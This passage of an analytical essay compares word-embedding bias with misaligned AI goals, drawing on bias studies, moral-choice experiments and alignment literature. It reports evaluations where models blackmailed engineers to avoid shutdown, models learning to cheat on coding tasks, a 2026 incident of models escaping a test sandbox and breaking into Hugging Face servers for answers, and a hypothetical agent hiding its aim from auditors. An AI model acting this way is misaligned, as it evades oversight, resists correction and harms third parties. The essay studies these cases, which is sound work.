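Alignment thus did what its designers presumably wanted on the direct question but made the indirect result much worse. Sun and colleagues attribute the worse result to the ambiguity of "black" and "white", which can be races or colours. When they told the aligned model to treat the words purely as colours, the figure was almost the same, at 93.6 per cent. When they instead used names such as DeShawn and Jake, it fell to 38.5 per cent, below chance. They argue that the aligned model avoids stereotypes once it represents a prompt as being about race, but often doesn't represent ambiguous prompts that way.

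They tested this explanation on the smaller Llama 3 8B by copying the model's internal activity for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts into a new prompt that asked whether a word referred to race or colour. Activity from the aligned model shifted the answer towards colour, while activity from the unaligned model gave a nearly even split between the two.

They then replaced the activity for the two words with activity from a prompt about race, which reduced the aligned 8B model's implicit bias from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. Further training on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as races reduced it to 42.4 per cent. Training only the first 20 of the model's 32 layers in this way worked just as well and also reduced explicit bias from 61.1 to 11.5 per cent.

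That last starting figure fits the explanation poorly. Alignment had supposedly trained the model to reject stereotypes whenever it recognised race, yet the aligned 8B model still agreed with most explicit stereotypes. The evidence about the mechanism therefore comes from a model that shows only half of the larger model's pattern.

It is also debatable whether the 91.4 per cent figure measures racial bias. If the model treats "black" as a colour, it may pair the word with "revolver" because guns are often black, or with "tragic" because black is associated with mourning. Sun and colleagues count any pairing that a reader could plausibly interpret as racial, which is a reasonable standard for judging harm but less convincing for judging what the model has learned about people. The result for names suggests that alignment works considerably better when the prompt is clearly about people.

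The general pattern doesn't depend on this one ambiguity. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), which compares seven kinds of task and nine kinds of bias, cites earlier work in which models passed explicit tests but still showed widespread implicit bias. Another study it cites found that explicit bias fell and implicit bias rose as models got larger.

Debiasing an embedding and aligning Llama 3 both improved the result that people were most likely to check, but in both cases the stereotype still appeared in a less direct test. The two cases have little else in common. Projection made gender somewhat harder to recover, whereas alignment raised the implicit bias score well above its starting level. An embedding also has one fixed vector for "nurse", so any gender information that debiasing leaves in that vector is present in every application. Llama 3 responds to context, so training can change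 its answers to one kind of question and leave its answers to another unchanged or worse. The remedies are also nearly opposite. Gonen and Goldberg's results imply that developers would have to remove more information about gender, while Sun and colleagues reduced bias by making race more prominent.

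## What does embedding bias show about learning values from human text?

A machine that learns from human writing could learn how people talk, what they approve of, or what they would approve of after careful thought. Embedding bias is direct evidence only of how people talk. Teaching machines values from text requires finding out at least what people approve of, and preferably what they would still approve of after careful thought.

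### Talk, approval and reflection

The nurse example shows how these differ:

| What a machine might learn | Example | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How people talk | "Nurse" appears among the same words as "she" | Word counts, embeddings |
| What people approve of | Most people think hospitals should hire men as nurses | Surveys, ratings, moral judgements |
| What people would endorse on reflection | Some who object to male nurses would change their minds if they knew more | Informed discussion and argument |

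An association can outlast the belief behind it. Bryson, who co-wrote the WEAT paper, gave the example of left and right hands in a 2017 blog post. In an Implicit Association Test, people find it much easier to pair "good" with the right hand and "bad" with the left than the reverse, although for centuries almost no one in Europe has believed that the left side of the body is bad.

People can also behave better than their associations would suggest. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the WEAT paper, cites a laboratory study in which people's implicit bias did not predict how well they cooperated.

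Some WEAT tests measure how closely names are associated with pleasant and unpleasant words. The unpleasant words include "cancer", "grief" and "poverty", which are misfortunes rather than wrongs. A name that lies close to them has unhappy associations in print, but this doesn't tell us whether the writers disapproved of people with that name or how they thought anyone should treat them.

### "Should I murder people?"

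Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, took a more hopeful view. They thought that if a machine can learn prejudices from text, it can learn moral norms from text too. They used the Universal Sentence Encoder, a program that turns a whole sentence into a vector. To score an action such as murdering people, they put it into a question, q, and compared the question with two answers, a ("Yes, I should") and b ("No, I should not"):

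$$\text{score}=\cos(\vec{a},\vec{q})-\cos(\vec{b},\vec{q})$$

A positive score means the question lies closer to "yes". The researchers averaged the scores from ten templates, including "Is it okay to …?", "May I …?" and "Is it polite to …?".

To choose the actions, they went back to the word2vec embedding of Google News. They scored about 20,000 verbs with the first step of WEAT, using lists of positive and negative words. They called the 50 most positive verbs Dos and the 50 most negative Don'ts, then ran both groups through the question templates. Some of the results were:

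| Do | Score | Don't | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.348 | Harm | −0.730 |
| Picnic | 0.260 | Slander | −0.600 |
| Hug | 0.233 | Rot | −0.551 |
| Brunch | 0.225 | Murder | −0.515 |

The Dos averaged −0.007 and the Don'ts −0.369, a gap far too large to be chance. The verbs' word scores and sentence scores had a correlation of 0.73. Jentzsch and colleagues concluded that text contains "accurate imprints" of our moral choices. They suggested that developers could edit an embedding to remove the link between nurses and women but keep the rule against killing people, and that this could help make reinforcement learning safe.

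The experiment mainly shows that a second program, trained on different text, has learned similar associations, because the researchers had picked the verbs for their pleasant or unpleasant associations. "Rot" scores worse than "murder", though rotting isn't morally wrong, and "brunch" scores well, though nobody has a duty to brunch. The correlation is not evidence that the method can tell a bad act from a worse one, since it would still be about 0.72 if we replaced every word score with a bare label, Do or Don't (0.181, half the gap between the two averages, divided by 0.25, the spread of all the sentence scores).

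The same method also reproduced gender stereotypes. The researchers compared the answers "Yes, she was" and "Yes, he was" to questions such as "Was the nurse here today?", and "nurse" scored 0.724 towards "she". Like WEAT's results for flowers and for names, the scores don't show which association to keep.

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020) then tested whole phrases in a longer article, also called *The Moral Choice Machine*. The method sensibly ranked killing time above killing mosquitoes, and killing mosquitoes above killing people. But it also put torturing prisoners among the Dos and scored eating animal products below killing people. Adding positive adjectives to a phrase could reverse its rating. "Harm people" scored −0.058, while "harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" scored 0.019.

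The researchers also retrained the encoder on different bodies of text. In news from 1987 and 1996–97, marrying and becoming a good parent came out as extremely positive. In news from 2008–09, both ranked lower, and going to work and school ranked higher. TU Darmstadt's *Developing a moral compass from human texts* compares the method to a microscope for studying the moral values in collections of text. That seems a better use than guiding a machine's decisions. A historian wants a measure that changes with the text, but a machine that relied on it would have different values depending on which texts it was given.

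### From what people approve of to what is right

Asking people directly what they approve of might work better. In 2021 Jiang and colleagues introduced Delphi, a language model trained on people's judgements of everyday situations. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to their paper, objects that the training data mixed morality with other things. For example, Delphi answered "It's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly unethical.

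In their reply, the critics also object to averaging moral judgements. In a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was very close. Averaging worked because there was a correct answer and the errors in either direction largely cancelled out. The critics deny that ethics is like this, because people form and revise their norms through debate and dissent. Someone who believes in moral facts might disagree, but averaging would still fail wherever most people make the same mistake, as they have often done about the status of women.

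Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes the general argument that we can't work out what anyone ought to do from facts about people's behavior and beliefs alone, because people could be mistaken. Gabriel concludes that inference from large bodies of human data cannot by itself solve the problem of value alignment.

He considers three ways to avoid writing down moral principles. A machine could imitate a moral expert, infer values from the behaviour of many people, or learn through a simulated evolution that selects the most moral agents. But someone still has to decide who the expert is, whose behaviour should count and whether that includes sociopaths, or what makes one agent more moral than another.

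Embedding bias illustrates this argument with a concrete case in which copying people would clearly be a mistake. The argument doesn't depend on that case, because designers would need a reason to treat human writing as a guide to what machines should do even if nobody had ever written a prejudiced sentence.

One could reply that designers need only a single moral assumption, for instance that machines should do what people would endorse on reflection, and could then use text as evidence of this. Gabriel's conclusion is compatible with this reply, since he says only that data is not enough by itself. He is looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. But the assumption has to come from outside the data, and text is much better evidence of what people have said than of what they would say after thinking harder.

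### Change the meaning or the behaviour?

Bryson and her co-authors, who developed WEAT, were wary of deleting the associations they had found. In July 2016, soon after the homemaker paper appeared, Bryson wrote a blog post asking who would choose the new meanings if software stopped using words as people do. Academics, newspaper editors and bodies such as the Académie française have long influenced language deliberately. Bryson asked whether we want technology companies to set new norms now, and whether the law would regulate them. She and her co-authors had been more interested in giving people measurements of bias that they could use to change their own culture deliberately.

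In their 2016 draft, the researchers go as far as saying that "bias is meaning". They start from the theory that a word's meaning is how people use it, which implies that removing the bias also removes some of the meaning. They add that an algorithm cannot identify harmful biases from patterns of words alone. Societies also change their minds about what counts as prejudice. The researchers found that embeddings reproduce the greater stigma of mental illness compared with physical illness, and asked who should decide whether to correct it.

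The slogan did not last. Hal Daumé III commented on *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a Princeton CITP blog post about the draft, that he could not see why "male" should be part of the meaning of "doctor" even if the two are correlated. Bryson replied that it might be going too far to say that all bias is meaning. She later called the published paper "way better and more accurate" and said she thought she and her co-authors were all "slightly mortified" by bits of the draft.

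Caliskan-Islam and colleagues kept their main practical proposal, which was to correct what a system does with an association. The draft gives the example of a simple program that rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant their words are, and so would give a lower score to a review that mentioned African American names. They wanted AI systems to have something like the human ability to learn an explicit rule, such as "prejudice is bad", and act on it despite an association.

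In the 2017 version, Caliskan and colleagues recommended "the explicit characterization of acceptable behavior". Developers could do this with mathematical definitions of non-discrimination, or with rules of conduct in a separate part of the system. Bryson pointed out that phone keyboards already do something similar. They predict the next word from what people usually write, but they never complete certain words.

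Gonen and Goldberg later recovered gender from debiased embeddings, which is a good reason not to rely on deletion. But a hiring program is harder to correct than a keyboard, because developers can give a keyboard a list of banned words, while a hiring program's prejudice may show only in how it ranks applicants. Developers would have to compare its results for different groups and decide which differences are unfair. The draft also advises them to choose training text with as little prejudice as possible, which fits awkwardly with its view that "awareness is better than blindness".

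### The objections are in the text too

People also write against prejudice, so a better learner might pick up their objections along with the stereotypes. Word embeddings are bad at learning such objections. Harald Korneliussen, another commenter on the Princeton CITP post, worried that a text ranting about the association between men and programming would probably strengthen it.

The earlier example, in which "nurse" appears near "she" 80 times and near "he" 20 times, shows how this could happen. Suppose we add 20 sentences to a large body of text, and ignore the tiny change in how common the pronouns are:

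| Added 20 times | Near "she" | Near "he" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 20 | 2.0 bits |
| "A nurse is not always a she." | 100 | 20 | 2.3 bits |
| "A nurse can be a he or a she." | 100 | 40 | 1.3 bits |
| "A nurse is a she, never a he." | 100 | 40 | 1.3 bits |

The first objection strengthens the stereotype. The second objection and the openly sexist sentence each weaken it by the same amount, because the calculation doesn't depend on the claims in the sentences.

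Language models can learn much more from whole sentences. But the aligned Llama 3 70B rejected most stereotypes when asked directly and repeated them in the indirect test. It had apparently learned both the stereotypes and the objection to them without applying the objection consistently.

Blackmail is a harder test because people condemn it far more consistently than they condemn stereotypes. The AI company Anthropic, quoted on skybrian's page *Teaching Claude why*, reports that its model Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time in an evaluation built on fictional dilemmas. In one scenario, models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to *How Anthropic aligns its models*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, the behaviour came from the model's initial training on text and not from misaligned rewards later in training.

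If that is right, a model can read many condemnations of blackmail and still commit it. It has presumably also read plenty of fiction in which cornered characters resort to blackmail. A better learner may well learn society's objections, but it won't necessarily act on them.

### Copying preferences

In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) use embedding bias to argue against copying human preferences. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Supporters of pluralistic alignment object that this averages out disagreement, and want models to represent the values of different groups.

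Kazeev and Phan cite the homemaker and WEAT papers as evidence that systems trained on human data reproduce the prejudices in that data. They argue that faithfully representing every group's typical view of gender roles would offer a choice of biases rather than remove bias.

They would instead train AI to be competent, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within those limits, it could adapt to local customs and reasonable differences in values. They chose these standards because each can be checked against something other than popularity, as a forecast can be checked against what happens. Ratings are a poor substitute because people say they want accurate answers but tend to reward answers that agree with them, so models learn to flatter.

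The embedding results support only part of this argument. They show that human text contains prejudice but not that people prefer it, as the example of left and right hands shows. Surveys are better evidence of preferences. Kazeev and Phan cite an estimate that roughly 30 per cent of adults worldwide believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and a system that copied its users' values would have to take that view seriously.

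Kazeev and Phan's floor also has trouble with the nurse example. Accuracy is a reason to keep the association between nurses and women, because most nurses are women, but competence is a reason not to use it in hiring, because it is weak evidence of whether a particular applicant can do the job. Neither settles whether women should have careers at all. They concede that values about gender roles have no external benchmark, so by their own test, opposing views on women's careers might count as legitimate differences to which AI should adapt. Yet they clearly don't want AI to reproduce misogyny, so they seem to need a principle of equality as well, which a benchmark can't provide.

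They also reject the best-known proposal for following what people would endorse on reflection, Yudkowsky's idea that machines should do what we would want if we knew more and thought faster, because developers would first have to work out what we would want, whereas they can test a model's accuracy today. This is a fair practical point, but an accuracy test doesn't show which of two accurate systems treats women better.

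### Teaching the reasons

Developers can also write down the values they want a model to have, explain them, and train the model on that text. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a document that describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude and explains why. Anthropic uses the document in training but warns that Claude might not always live up to it.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent misbehaviour such as the blackmail. Training on documents about the constitution helped, and so did training on stories about AIs that behave well. Training the model to advise people who face ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on one test to about zero. Training it directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits.

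Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that, in one test, training on examples of good responses cut the blackmail rate from 22 to 15 per cent. The rate fell to 3 per cent when the same responses also included ethical deliberation. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of advice on dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of material that imitated the test.

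The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a related experiment that varied the explanation for a behaviour while keeping the behaviour the same. Chloe Li's team took two identical models and trained one on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by pro-American values, and the other on documents that explained them by affordability. The team then trained both models to express those preferences. Afterwards, the first model leaned towards pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products in areas such as art and fashion.

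The team also used this method to reduce blackmail and similar behaviour. The average rate fell from 54 to 7 per cent in one model and from 68 to 5 per cent in another. Documents that explained the values behind rules worked better than lists of rules, which models sometimes reinterpreted to justify harmful actions. The Decoder notes that the researchers studied only one form of misalignment and did not test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning.

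This training resembles what Bryson and her co-authors recommended, since the model absorbs associations from ordinary text and then receives explicit instruction. But they suggested keeping the rules in a separate part of the system, where developers could inspect them. Anthropic's training changes the same network that learned from the text, so developers have to test whether the instruction worked. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026) reports one such test, in which researchers divided the constitution into 205 rules. Newer models trained on the constitution broke the rules much less often than older ones, but Claude still occasionally used fabricated data.

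The results are also compatible with Gabriel's argument. A model can learn values from text, but in these experiments people first decided which values the text should explain, and the cheese experiment shows that the same method can teach quite different values. Bryson's question about whether technology companies should set new norms therefore applies even more directly to a constitution than to a debiased embedding. Publishing the constitution at least lets outsiders read the company's choices and object to them, which is much harder when the values are implicit in thousands of people's ratings.

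## Did the comparison clarify or blur the difference between unfair systems and misaligned goals?

The comparison made it clearer that a system can succeed at its task and still learn something people don't want, but it also made an unfair system easier to confuse with one that has a misaligned goal. A biased embedding counts as misaligned if alignment means doing what people want, but not if it means trying to do what they want, because an embedding doesn't try to do anything.

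Unfairness and misaligned goals can each occur without the other. A recruiter who prefers men and has a perfectly obedient AI assistant can produce unfair results without the assistant having a misaligned goal. The opposite could happen if a company let a capable AI agent choose its staff, and the agent had acquired an unintended goal during training of controlling as many of the company's computers as it could. The agent would hide this goal because the developers would retrain it if they found out. It would shortlist people who seemed unlikely to question its work, but might happen to pick as many women as men. An auditor checking the shortlists for discrimination would then find nothing wrong.

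The same questions get different answers for a biased embedding, the CoastRunners boat and this hypothetical agent:

| Question | Biased embedding | CoastRunners boat | Agent that hides its aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it pursue a goal? | No | Points, in a loose sense | Yes, one that nobody intended |
| Does it exploit its objective? | No | Yes | Yes, by seeming to share it |
| Does greater capability make the failure worse? | Not by itself | Yes | Yes |
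| Would it resist correction? | No | No | Yes, if that served its aim |
| Who is harmed? | People whom products built on it treat unfairly | Nobody | Potentially anyone it can affect |
| Do people agree that it is a failure? | Only for some uses | Yes | Yes, once they discover it |
| Is it misaligned in the broad sense? | Yes, if its users wanted neutral vectors | Yes | Yes |
| Is it misaligned in the narrow sense? | No | Doubtful | Yes |

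### Goals and concealment

Whether the boat pursues a goal depends on how strictly we define a goal. Gabriel and Ghazavi borrow an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can understand a simple artefact from its mechanism or design, but they find it most useful to think of AI systems as rational agents with goals and intentions. This works for the boat. If we assume that it is trying to score points, we can explain why it times its laps to the targets and keeps going while on fire. The assumption doesn't help with an embedding, because saying that it wants nurses to be women tells us nothing that we couldn't learn from the vectors.

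Even the boat may not have a goal in Christiano's sense, because it may have learned only some steering habits that earned points.

Kenton and colleagues discuss systems like the hypothetical agent as cases of "deceptive alignment", a term from 2019 research by Evan Hubinger and others. Training can produce a system with its own objective, which may act as if it shared the training objective in order to achieve its own. It would then score as well as a system that really did share the training objective. Kenton and colleagues add that developers couldn't tell which kind of system they had by asking it what it is trying to do, because they wouldn't know whether to trust the answer.

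The difference between unfair systems and misaligned goals affects how much a test can reveal. An embedding's WEAT score does not depend on who runs the test or what they plan to do with the result, but an agent may recognise a test and change its behaviour. A test can also miss stereotypes, as happened with the aligned Llama 3. Researchers needed only a better test to find those, but an agent with a hidden aim might pass the better test too.

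Kenton and colleagues define deception without requiring an intention to mislead. A signal is deceptive if someone's response to it benefits the sender and would be appropriate if some claim were true, but the claim is false. For a machine, "benefit" can mean a better score on its objective. The robot hand that only seemed to hold an object fits this definition because the evaluator's mistaken approval raised its reward.

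A stereotyped embedding could mislead a recruiter just as badly, but the recruiter's mistake wouldn't improve the embedding's score on anything, so under the definition it is an error, not a deception. Kenton and colleagues think the distinction matters in practice because developers may never get rid of every error, but they can try to design an objective that doesn't reward deceiving people.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system weakly strategic if its reward differs from what people value, because the machine and the people then each try to do well by their own measure, even if the other does worse. A strongly strategic system goes further and might rewrite its reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people. The boat is weakly strategic, since it scored well in a way OpenAI didn't want but couldn't stop OpenAI from changing the reward, while the hypothetical agent is strongly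 strategic. Neither term fits an embedding, which takes no actions. Companies that have built products on a biased embedding may still resist replacing it, but that resistance comes from people.

### Ability, reach and harm

Greater skill would probably help the boat collect more points but not race better. Kenton and colleagues point out that a more capable agent may also game its objective or tamper with its feedback more efficiently, which leaves people less time to step in. Training word2vec on more text does not enable it to do either.

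An embedding becomes more harmful as more products use it. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026) proposes that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. On this view, AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because it had one well-defined task and few people had a direct stake in it. LaCroix presents this as a claim about the structure of alignment problems, not as a theorem. It fits embeddings well, since the same vector for "nurse" does no harm in a linguist's experiment but could keep people from getting jobs when recruitment software uses it.

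The embedding and the boat also differ in their potential for harm and in whether people agree that they are failures. OpenAI called the boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing", at least in a video game, and nobody defends it as a good way to race. An embedding's stereotypes could hurt people, but a historian of prejudice wants to keep them. LaCroix argues that a system is always aligned or misaligned relative to particular people, so it can serve the company that owns it while failing those it affects. The embedding illustrates this much better than the boat. Neither example suits a writer who wants an undisputed failure that also hurts someone.

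### LaCroix's case for including bias

LaCroix had already defended a broad use of "alignment" in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022). The paper starts from the principal–agent problem in economics, in which one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act for them. For example, a customer who orders groceries online wants fresh food, but the grocer wants to get rid of items near their expiry date, and the customer can't watch the grocer choose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had called this problem an analogue of AI alignment. LaCroix goes further and claims that the two have the same formal structure.

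From there LaCroix argues that language is necessary for alignment. Principal–agent problems arise mainly because one side knows things that the other doesn't. To solve the harder ones, the two sides have to exchange complicated information, and no other form of communication is as flexible as language. If alignment has the same structure, aligning a machine with complex values also requires language.

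Before reaching this conclusion, LaCroix counts machine bias and unfairness as value-alignment problems, "at least to the extent that we do not want or intend" models to act in racist, sexist or otherwise discriminatory ways. He refers readers to Christian's book and ProPublica's COMPAS investigation for examples, but not to the homemaker or WEAT papers.

The claim is right if alignment means doing what people want, but it depends mostly on the condition about what "we" want. LaCroix also writes that essentially any problem within the model can count as a value-alignment problem, including losing control of a superintelligent machine. If the category is that wide, classifying bias as an alignment problem shows that someone is unhappy with a system, but little about the cause or the remedy.

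Another passage in the 2022 paper is more helpful. When someone asked the image generator DALL-E mini for a self-portrait, it produced pictures of apparently white men. LaCroix writes that it would be strange to conclude that the program thinks it is a white man. Its training data had paired the word "self-portrait" with pictures of such men, and the program reproduced the correlation. The case closely resembles the nurse example, and LaCroix describes the bias without attributing any belief or aim to the program.

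Embedding bias is also a good test of LaCroix's view that unequal information is the real cause of alignment problems. Developers who downloaded Google's vectors didn't know which stereotypes they contained, which seems to support the view. But the stereotypes remained after researchers published them, and developers still had to decide what to do.

LaCroix's later work handles this better. *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2024), the accepted journal version, repeats the claim about bias almost word for word but adds a new definition, under which an alignment problem can arise either from a gap between the machine's objective and what its principal really wants, or from unequal information. The 2024 paper still argues that misaligned values can't cause the problem on their own. In the 2026 paper, LaCroix accepts that they can in machines,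 because people have to program a machine's objective and can't specify it completely.

The 2026 paper uses predictive policing as its example of bias. The software's stated purpose is to reduce crime by sending police where they are most needed. Nobody can observe future crime, so developers train the software on past arrests, which are a better record of where the police have been than of where crimes happened. Officers make more arrests in places they already patrol heavily, and the software then recommends more patrols there.

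Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but one gets 60 of the city's 100 patrols. If arrests rise in proportion to patrols, that district accounts for 60 per cent of arrests. A program that assigns patrols in proportion to arrests will keep the split at 60 to 40 indefinitely. If the program instead moves ten patrols a month to the district with more arrests, all 100 will be there after four months.

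Here an unfair system gets worse because its output changes the data it later learns from, even though it doesn't become more capable or acquire a goal of its own. A word embedding doesn't create such a loop by itself. Kenton and colleagues warned of a similar loop in language models, whose output ends up on the web and then in the training text of later models.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, a textbook by LaCroix (2025), applies the same approach to much of AI ethics. According to Nyrup (2026), in the review *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, the book treats bias as a problem with a system's objectives. Nyrup would keep the name "value alignment problem" for objectives alone. Broadview Press's case study for the book analyses the boat under the same heading as bias, whereas the AI Incident Database lists the boat under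 safety failures and has a separate category for discrimination. The two schemes are compatible because LaCroix groups failures by cause and the database groups them by kind of risk.

LaCroix's scheme misses an important difference between the embedding and the hypothetical agent. The agent is more worrying because its hidden aim gives it a reason to keep the developers uninformed. LaCroix would treat that aim mainly as a problem of information, since the developers can't see it, but people can't see an embedding's stereotypes by reading its columns of numbers either.

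### What the example makes clearer

Embedding bias has the advantage of being real. Anyone can download the vectors and check, whereas people have to imagine the hypothetical agent. Familiar harms may also hold people's attention better. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and argues that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public engagement. It reports that concern rises when the message is about harms closer to people's lives, such as lost jobs, unstable relationships and poor mental health.

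Bias isn't among those examples. Someone who starts to worry about AI because of a sexist analogy may still not understand how a machine could come to hide its aims.

The example is also easy to follow, though the nurse sum is short partly because it omits the rule that excludes "doctor" as an answer. For a teacher, the match between embeddings and employment figures is better evidence but takes more explaining.

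The example is most useful for countering the assumption that a system with a good score must be a good system. Word2vec did well on its analogy tests while carrying stereotypes that the tests didn't measure. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of how well its programs could race, since the boat that never finished would have scored as an excellent racer.

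The two cases support different lessons, though. Readers can learn from the embedding that a score may miss something important, but they need the boat to see that pursuing the score can itself cause the trouble. OpenAI also complained that behaviour like the boat's breaks the basic engineering rule that systems should be reliable and predictable. A finished embedding is predictable, since it gives the same answer every time, but it is still biased.

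### What it makes harder to see

If biased text produces biased vectors, the obvious fix is to use less biased text. A reader who thinks of embedding bias as the standard case of misalignment may therefore expect unbiased data to prevent misaligned goals as well.

One reply is that data does affect goals. Anthropic made models less likely to blackmail by training them on different text, so a reader who associates misalignment with data isn't entirely wrong. The history of debiasing is also a reason to doubt that cleaning is easy.

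The reply is incomplete. Kenton and colleagues point out that a capable agent may behave badly even if its objective is correct, because it can acquire secondary aims in pursuit of the main one, such as tampering with people's feedback. This can happen even if the training data contains no mistakes. Developers who retrain an agent with a hidden aim also have to worry that it will pretend to have changed. Debiasing an embedding carries no such risk, so readers won't learn about it from the embedding example.

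Another objection is that the comparison makes discrimination look like a lesser problem that matters because it precedes a worse one. If a writer presents a sexist hiring program as a small, early version of a machine that escapes human control, the women it rejects seem to matter mainly as a warning, even though their treatment would be wrong if no machine ever escaped control.

Part of this objection is about attention, and *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested that part. It reports three online experiments in which participants saw different accounts of the risks of AI. According to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities, more than 10,000 people from the United States and Britain took part. Participants remained highly concerned about present problems even after seeing dramatic warnings about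 the future. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion shouldn't be "either-or".

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that readers can only worry about one problem at a time. They don't show how companies and governments divide their money and staff between the two problems, and they didn't test the embedding example. They also can't resolve the complaint about respect, since a person can be concerned about both problems and still treat one as practice for the other.

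Writers can avoid most of that by presenting unfair systems and misaligned goals as separate problems with something in common. Gabriel and Ghazavi come close to this, because they describe unfair systems as a present failure and credit fairness researchers with work that alignment researchers need.

### Language models that act

When a language model acts as an agent, the network that learned people's word associations also selects its actions. This removes one of the clearest differences between an embedding and the hypothetical agent. If such a model screens job applicants, its stereotypes can influence whom it rejects without a separate ranking program.

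Recent findings connect the boat more closely with the hypothetical agent. Anthropic had earlier compared the boat with language models that flatter their users, and studied how this kind of gaming could develop into something worse. In a 2025 experiment, a language model that had first trained on artificial documents learned to cheat on programming tasks from a developer's real training. As it did, its misalignment scores rose on all six of the researchers' evaluations, which covered other kinds of bad behaviour. So a system that learns to exploit its objective in one kind of task may also become less trustworthy in others.

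In 2026, two OpenAI models behaved rather like the boat, but with far more skill. OpenAI had relaxed their usual refusals to test whether they could find and exploit real security flaws. The models used a lot of computing power trying to escape the isolated test environment instead of solving the problem. They found an unknown flaw in outside software that OpenAI used and got onto the internet through it. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and reached the test's solutions.

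In this incident, the models exploited the test, their ability made the failure worse, and another company suffered the break-in. That makes it closer than the boat example to what people fear from a misaligned agent. It doesn't show that the models had a hidden long-term aim, because we would also expect a system pursuing only a high score to steal the answers.

We can't learn much about stereotypes from either finding, because both concern systems that found improper ways to succeed, and a model can be biased without doing that. To tell a biased agent from one with a misaligned goal, developers could look at how the agent responds to correction. Suppose a hiring agent is told to treat applicants equally but ranks men higher. If it changes its rankings once an auditor points out the pattern, it was probably trying to follow the instructions and doing it badly. Christiano might well call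 it aligned, like the assistant who bought apples for someone who preferred oranges. If it starts to hide the pattern from the auditor, it has some other aim.

One such test wouldn't be enough, because an agent with a hidden aim might correct its rankings just to avoid suspicion. Gabriel and Ghazavi treat compassion in machines as a standing disposition, which depends on what the agent would do in many circumstances and not on any one decision. Developers would likewise have to check the hiring agent in many circumstances, including some in which it has no reason to think anyone is watching.

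### Uses that hold and uses that mislead

Writers can safely use embedding bias to make points that don't depend on the embedding having a goal. It can show that a good score may hide an unwanted result, or that people may want different things from the same system. It can also serve as a warning about learning values from text, as long as the writer adds that an embedding records how people talk, not what they approve of.

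The word-embedding example misleads when writers use it as evidence that machines develop their own aims, or that the stereotypes in today's systems will lead to a loss of control later. The boat is better evidence that a system can pursue the wrong thing, and the break-in at Hugging Face shows what can happen when such a system is highly capable. Predictive policing is the better example of unfairness that gets worse over time.

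Much of the remaining confusion comes from differing definitions of "alignment". Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call bias a fundamental alignment problem, and under their definition it is one. A reader who knows only Christiano's definition would take this to mean that biased software is trying to discriminate. Writers who use the example should say which definition they mean.

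## How did alignment researchers and fairness researchers receive the comparison?

Readers in the alignment field mostly accepted the chapters on bias in Christian's book without argument and discussed other topics. Fairness researchers criticised both research on embedding bias and research on alignment, but they seldom discussed embeddings as an example of misalignment.

### The people Christian interviewed

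In the Wiblin and Harris interview, Christian said that before he wrote the book, his idea that safety and fairness were one project was "pretty polarising". He said about half the people he talked to rejected it, though Dario Amodei agreed. He didn't name the people who disagreed, say which field they worked in or give their reasons, so that half could include both fairness researchers who resented the comparison and safety researchers who thought bias was trivial.

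"About half" is also a recollection rather than a count, and Christian told Wiblin he wasn't much motivated to interview people who thought advanced AI was a century away.

Little of this dispute appears in the book. Christian said he had tried to avoid debate and persuade people "by osmosis", with stories that would let them reach the conclusion themselves. The book puts embeddings and agents side by side and mostly leaves readers to connect them, which may be why reviewers rarely argued with the comparison.

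### What alignment readers noticed

Rohin Shah reviewed the book for the Alignment Newsletter in 2020. He listed gender bias among six present-day problems, along with the gorilla labels and the CoastRunners boat, but did not comment on it. None of the three long passages he had permission to reproduce from the book is about social bias.

One passage describes simulated creatures that evolved to like trees, where they could hide from predators. During their lives they learned to get more of what they liked, so they stopped leaving the trees and starved. Shah connected this with alignment researchers' existing worry about systems that acquire objectives of their own. Another passage describes how the psychologist B. F. Skinner taught a pigeon to bowl by rewarding small steps towards the right movement.

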